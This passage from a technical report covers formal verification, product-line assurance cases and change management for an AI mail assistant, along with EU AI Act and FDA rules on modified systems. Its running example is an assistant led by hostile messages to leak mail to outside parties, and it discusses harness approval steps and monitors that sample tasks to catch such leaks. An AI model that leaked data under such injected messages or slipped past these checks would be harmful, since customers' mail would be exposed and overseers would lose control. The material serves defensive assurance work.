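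For a reply of 500 tokens and ε = 0.001, the factor is e (about 2.7), so a failure rate of 1% could rise to at most 2.7%. For ε = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the bound is useless. Rounding weights to four bits probably changes some scores by much more than 0.01. The actual failure rate might hardly change, but this argument couldn't prove it. *SimCert* (2026) develops probabilistic guarantees for compressed networks, and these may be more practical than a worst-case bound.

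### Where the methods are usable now

The best candidates are small networks whose inputs are physical measurements, because engineers can state the input region and the allowed outputs as ranges of numbers. Besides ACAS Xu, the 2025 competition included networks that steer a taxiing aircraft, stabilise a drone and estimate how long a mechanical part will last. A manufacturer that ships such a network at two levels of precision could prove its rules for one version and reuse the branching tree to verify the other.

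Small classifiers that act as filters are a more tentative case. The competition included the sentence classifier and malware classifiers with 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters. The sentence classifier takes 30 numbers as input, so a proof about it leaves the embedding gap open. An attacker who rewords a message may produce numbers outside the verified region.

The mail assistant's vendor would be safer using a filter that relies only on facts the harness can measure, such as the number of recipients, the size of the attachments and whether the user has written to the address before. The vendor could then prove, for example, that the filter holds back every message to a new outside address with an attachment above ten megabytes. The proof about the harness could treat that result as a fixed rule, whichever of the verified copies a customer runs. If the vendor needed only this rule, a line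 of ordinary code would be simpler. A network is worth using only if it also makes judgements that nobody can write as rules, and the proof doesn't cover those.

Before relying on such a proof, an analyst should check several practical points:

- Training matters as much as the verifier. Ugare and colleagues left out networks without robust training from the FANC experiments because verification mostly failed even on the originals.
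- Some tools in the competition can report a property as holding without having proved it. SobolBox, for instance, samples many inputs and gives an answer that its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.
- The proof may concern a different network from the one that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verifiers check an exported version of the network and often assume exact real numbers, while the product calculates with rounded ones. A margin of 0.3 will probably survive the rounding in a small network, but a margin of a millionth may not.
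- "8-bit" can refer to storage or to arithmetic. The copies in the FANC experiments stored their weights with 8 bits but converted them back to floating-point numbers before calculating. A device that also calculates with 8-bit integers runs a different network and needs its own proof.

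## Keeping a result valid when the system changes

A proof or a test result applies to the system as it was when it was checked. The mail assistant's vendor will probably change a prompt, a tool or a model within weeks, and will then have to work out which results still hold. Repeating every check after every change would be safe but would take a lot of work, especially for measured failure rates. The vendor can avoid most of that work if it has recorded what each result depends on.

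### What to record with a result

The family-based search found that 180 of the 240 configurations can't leak mail. Six months later, that number alone won't tell an engineer whether a new harness release affects it. A usable record looks like this:

| Item | Entry for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Feature model | The formula F, and the code that enforces each constraint |
| Property | For every call c: G ( out(c) → O ok(c) ), with the definitions of "outside party", "approved" and "mail content" |
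| Model contract | Permissive |
| Presence condition | A ∨ ¬(S ∨ W), which 180 configurations satisfy |
| Assumptions and their evidence | The state machine matches the harness (scripted calls in all 24 combinations of tools and approval); the models act only through the harness (provider settings); people see the whole call before approving it (a test of the approval window) |
| Versions | The harness release, the state machine file and the model checker |

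The vendor should also record the 60 configurations that failed, with a counterexample, so that nobody later confuses them with configurations that nobody checked.

A measured failure rate needs a longer record, because more things can change it. The record should identify the model by its dated release or exact weights file, since an entry such as "M1, 4-bit" is too vague. It should also include the full text of the prompt and tool descriptions, the temperature, the test messages, the judge's model and wording, and the numbers of runs and failures.

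### Assurance cases for one product and for a family

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, together with the evidence. It splits a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until a proof, a test result or an expert's review can support each one directly.

*Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (Chechik, 2025), a conference keynote, gives an example of an assurance case for a car's driver-assistance system. The top claim is that the driver immediately regains full control whenever the system raises an alarm. The argument treats each alarm separately. For the alarm about an unknown following distance, the evidence is a formal verification of the controller and an expert's confirmation that the verified formula expresses the claim. For the hardware alarm, the evidence is a set of tests and a review of what they cover. The case also assumes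 that the driver is present, conscious and able-bodied, which no analysis of the software could establish.

Different cars have different alarms, so an assurance case written for one car doesn't fit a whole family. In a product-line assurance case, every claim has a presence condition, which specifies the cars it applies to. For example, the claim about following distance applies only to cars with a front radar, and a claim about unknown lane markings applies only to cars with lane detection. To get the case for one car, an engineer deletes the claims whose conditions that car doesn't meet. The evidence for the remaining claims must cover that car, so a verification result has to hold for every configuration in which its claim appears.

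*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, which Chechik co-wrote, gives exact rules for this. In every configuration where a claim applies, at least one of the smaller claims under it must also apply, and those that apply must together imply it. A smaller claim can't apply where its parent doesn't. If the evidence comes from a family-based tool, the case also needs a claim that the tool gives the same answer for each configuration as an ordinary tool would. Engineers have to support that claim only once per tool. The paper proves that a valid argument pattern for single products remains valid for a product family when a correct family-based analysis replaces the ordinary one.

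Here is a fragment for the mail assistant:

| | Claim | Presence condition | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mail content reaches an outside party without approval | A ∨ ¬(S ∨ W) | Claims 2 to 7 |
| 2 | The harness holds every outside call until a person approves it | A | Family-based search |
| 3 | The harness can't pass any outside call | ¬A ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬W | Family-based search |
| 4 | The state machine matches the harness | As claim 1 | Scripted calls and code review |
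| 5 | The model can act only through the harness | As claim 1 | Provider settings for M1, M2 and M3 |
| 6 | The approval window shows the recipient and the full contents | A | Test of the window |
| 7 | The formula expresses the property, and the search tool is correct | As claim 1 | Short runs written by hand; expert review |

Claim 2 covers 160 of the 180 configurations and claim 3 covers the other 20. The case for the law firm's copy, which has no approval step, omits claims 2 and 6. The travel agency's copy doesn't satisfy the condition of claim 1, so this fragment provides no assurance for it. That copy needs a different claim, such as "M1 with P2, S and W leaks in at most 1% of runs with this class of hostile messages", supported by 299 clean runs on a named release.

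The rules guarantee only that the top claim follows if the evidence is good. If the review of claim 4 were careless, the case would still satisfy the rules, but the top claim could be false.

### Finding what a change affects

Cars now receive software updates wirelessly, and Chechik points out that some owners won't install all of them. A manufacturer therefore has to assure old and new versions at the same time. The mail assistant's vendor has the same problem if some customers stay on last year's harness, and it can treat the harness release as one more option.

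After a change, the method in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* gives every part of the case one of three marks. "Reuse" means that the support still holds, "recheck" that it may or may not hold, and "revise" that something is missing. Each mark has its own presence condition, because the same evidence can remain good for some configurations and not for others. In practice, an analyst can proceed as follows:

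1. List what changed in the options, constraints, harness code, texts and versions.
2. Write a presence condition for the existing configurations that the change affects. Put configurations that didn't exist before in a separate group.
3. Go down the argument from the top claim, and look for smaller claims that are now missing or no longer needed.
4. Go through the evidence. Keep it wherever the change touches nothing that it depends on, and otherwise mark it for rechecking.
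5. Pass the marks upwards. In each configuration, a claim gets the worst mark of anything that supports it.
6. Redo the marked checks, fill the gaps and update the record.

The researchers tried this on a family of medical infusion pumps, which must stop giving a drug as soon as an alarm goes off. They added an option for programming the infusion, which brought a new alarm, and extended the existing display option with a history of past infusions. The family had 20 valid configurations before these changes and, by the paper's count, 25 after. Pumps with neither of these options kept all their assurance. Pumps with the display but not the new option needed a new model-checking run, though the expert reviews of the formula and the tools remained valid. Pumps with the new option had no assurance yet, and the new alarm needed its own argument.

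This shows that the method can work, but not how much effort it saves in a company. The researchers wrote the assurance case themselves and kept it small, and they note that real assurance processes may be harder to formalise.

A mistake in step 2 does the most damage. If the analyst thinks a change affects only pumps with a display, but it also alters code that every pump uses, the method will lead them to reuse evidence that no longer applies. Comparing the old and new code automatically is safer than relying on the developer's description of the change.

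### Adding a calendar tool

Suppose the vendor adds option E, the calendar tool mentioned earlier, which can send text to any address. The developers extend the approval step so that A covers invitations too. No constraint involves E, so the family doubles from 240 to 480 configurations.

The state machine needs two new transitions. When E and A are both on, the harness holds an invitation to an outside address, and the state changes from Read to Waiting. When E is on and A is off, the harness passes the invitation immediately, and the state changes from Read to Leak.

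Both transitions require E, so they change nothing in the 240 configurations without it, and the results for those configurations still hold. For the 240 new configurations, the ordering of permissions reduces the work to two checks. The first shows that the setting with all five tools and approval is safe, so every setting with approval and fewer tools is also safe. The second shows that the setting with only E and no approval can leak, so every setting that adds tools to it can leak too.

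| Configurations | Number | Mark after the change | Result after the new checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E off | 240 | Reuse | 180 safe, 60 can leak |
| E on, A on | 160 | Revise | Safe |
| E on, A off | 80 | Revise | Can leak |

A leak is now possible in 140 of the 480 configurations, those that satisfy ¬A ∧ (S ∨ W ∨ E). Twenty of the 80 new unsafe configurations, including the law firm's copy with the calendar switched on, would be safe without E.

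The analyst also has to update the assurance case. Claim 3 now applies only when E is also off. For claim 4, the scripted calls have to cover 24 new combinations of tools and approval. Claim 6 needs a new test to check that the window shows an invitation's text field as well as its title and guests. If the window hides the text field, the 160 configurations in the middle row aren't safe.

The old results hold only if the harness behaves as before when E is off. If the developers rewrote the approval code to handle invitations, the change also affects the 160 old configurations with A, and claim 2 needs rechecking for them. If the harness lists the calendar tool in the model's context even when E is off, the proofs still hold, but the measured failure rates may no longer apply because the model's input has changed.

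### Updating the model

A model update has almost the opposite effect. Suppose the provider replaces M1, which is in 96 of the original 240 configurations, with a new release. In 72 of those 96, the harness prevents a leak whatever the model does, so the proof still holds. The analyst only has to recheck claim 5, in case the new release comes with a tool that runs on the provider's servers.

In the other 24 configurations, safety depends on how often the model misuses its permissions, and the rates measured for the old release are no longer evidence for a limit on that frequency. To publish a list of all 60 configurations that can leak and stay 95% confident in the whole list, the vendor needs 706 new clean runs for each of the 24, or 16,944 in total. The old rates for false statements to customers are no longer valid evidence in any of the 96 configurations. An analyst can sometimes reuse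 part of a proof after a small network's weights change, but not for a model of M1's size.

| Change | Proof about the harness | Measured failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| New optional tool E | Stands with E off; 240 new configurations to check | Stand with E off; none yet with E on |
| New release of M1 | Stands if M1 still acts only through the harness | Lapse in 96 configurations |
| New wording of P2 | Stands | Lapse in 60 configurations |
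| New approval code | Needs rechecking in the 160 configurations with A | Need rechecking if the model sees different messages |
| New kind of attack on an unchanged system | Stands | Apply only to the old kinds of attack |

The counts in the last four rows refer to the original family. The final row is easy to overlook because nothing in the vendor's own files has changed. Someone has to follow published attacks and decide when the tested class of messages is out of date.

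A new release of the judge model also leaves every configuration unchanged, but rates from the new judge aren't comparable with rates from the old one. The vendor can keep using the old judge or regrade saved answers with the new one.

### Refusing and monitoring configurations

At start-up, the harness should check that the configuration is valid and that it satisfies A ∨ ¬(S ∨ W), the condition under which the property holds. The second check is needed because 60 of the original 240 configurations are valid but can leak. The harness should also compare its own version and the model's with the record. Ideally, it reads the condition from the same file as the assurance case, so that the two always match.

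After an update, some configurations will still be assured while others need a recheck. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* suggests releasing the update immediately for the first group and postponing it for the second. With the calendar tool, if the shared code hasn't changed, the vendor could ship the new harness immediately with E disabled and enable E once the two checks are done.

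The travel agency may still want one of the 60 configurations that can leak. The vendor can refuse, or it can monitor that configuration while it runs. *Reducing Configurations to Monitor in a Software Product Line* (Kim, Bodden and colleagues, 2010) presents a static analysis that finds the combinations of options that can never violate a given safety property, so that only the remaining programs need a monitor. The analysis worked particularly well for properties that involve many optional features. For the mail assistant, the family-based search already separates the configurations this way, so only 60 of the 240 need monitoring.

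Blocking every unapproved outside call would stop the assistant from answering customers automatically. A monitor that only reports suspicious calls avoids this, but the first leak has already happened by the time anyone reads the report.

Reports can also show that a measured rate no longer holds. Suppose the vendor accepted a limit of 0.005 harmful sends per task, and a person reviews 1,000 randomly chosen tasks each month. At exactly that rate, the sample would contain five harmful sends on average, and twelve or more only about 0.5% of the time, so twelve is a reasonable threshold for switching the configuration off. But if the true rate doubled to 0.01, a month's review would reach twelve only about 30% of the time, so a review of this size detects a sudden collapse in safety much better than a gradual decline.

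### How the law treats variants and changes

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as biometrics. An ordinary mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants probably would be. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer continues to use it.

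SysArt's guide to the Act describes this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation.

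This rule is law but does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its explanation of the changes to Article 43 does not mention any change to the rule on substantial modification. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules now start to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

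Article 43 contains no test for deciding when two configurations count as the same system. A vendor has a better argument that switching on the calendar later was a planned change if its first assessment described all 480 configurations. Replacing M1 is harder to fit into the exception, which covers systems that keep learning rather than systems whose provider swaps one model for another. A proof that mail can't leak would help in either case, but it would not show that the system meets the Act's other requirements.

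Article 43 doesn't require proofs or set a number of test runs either. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For biometrics, an outside body must take part if the provider hasn't fully applied the official technical standards, or if none exist. The provider's technical documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the system after its release. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

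The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. As published in July 2025, it allows a lighter assessment of a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The requirements include benchmark results that show no greater dangerous capability, and enough knowledge of both models to rule out other differences that would raise the risk. The second requirement matters because benchmark scores can hide a loss of safety, as they did for Kadadekar's quantized models.

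For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, the results it must achieve, and the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the tests succeed.
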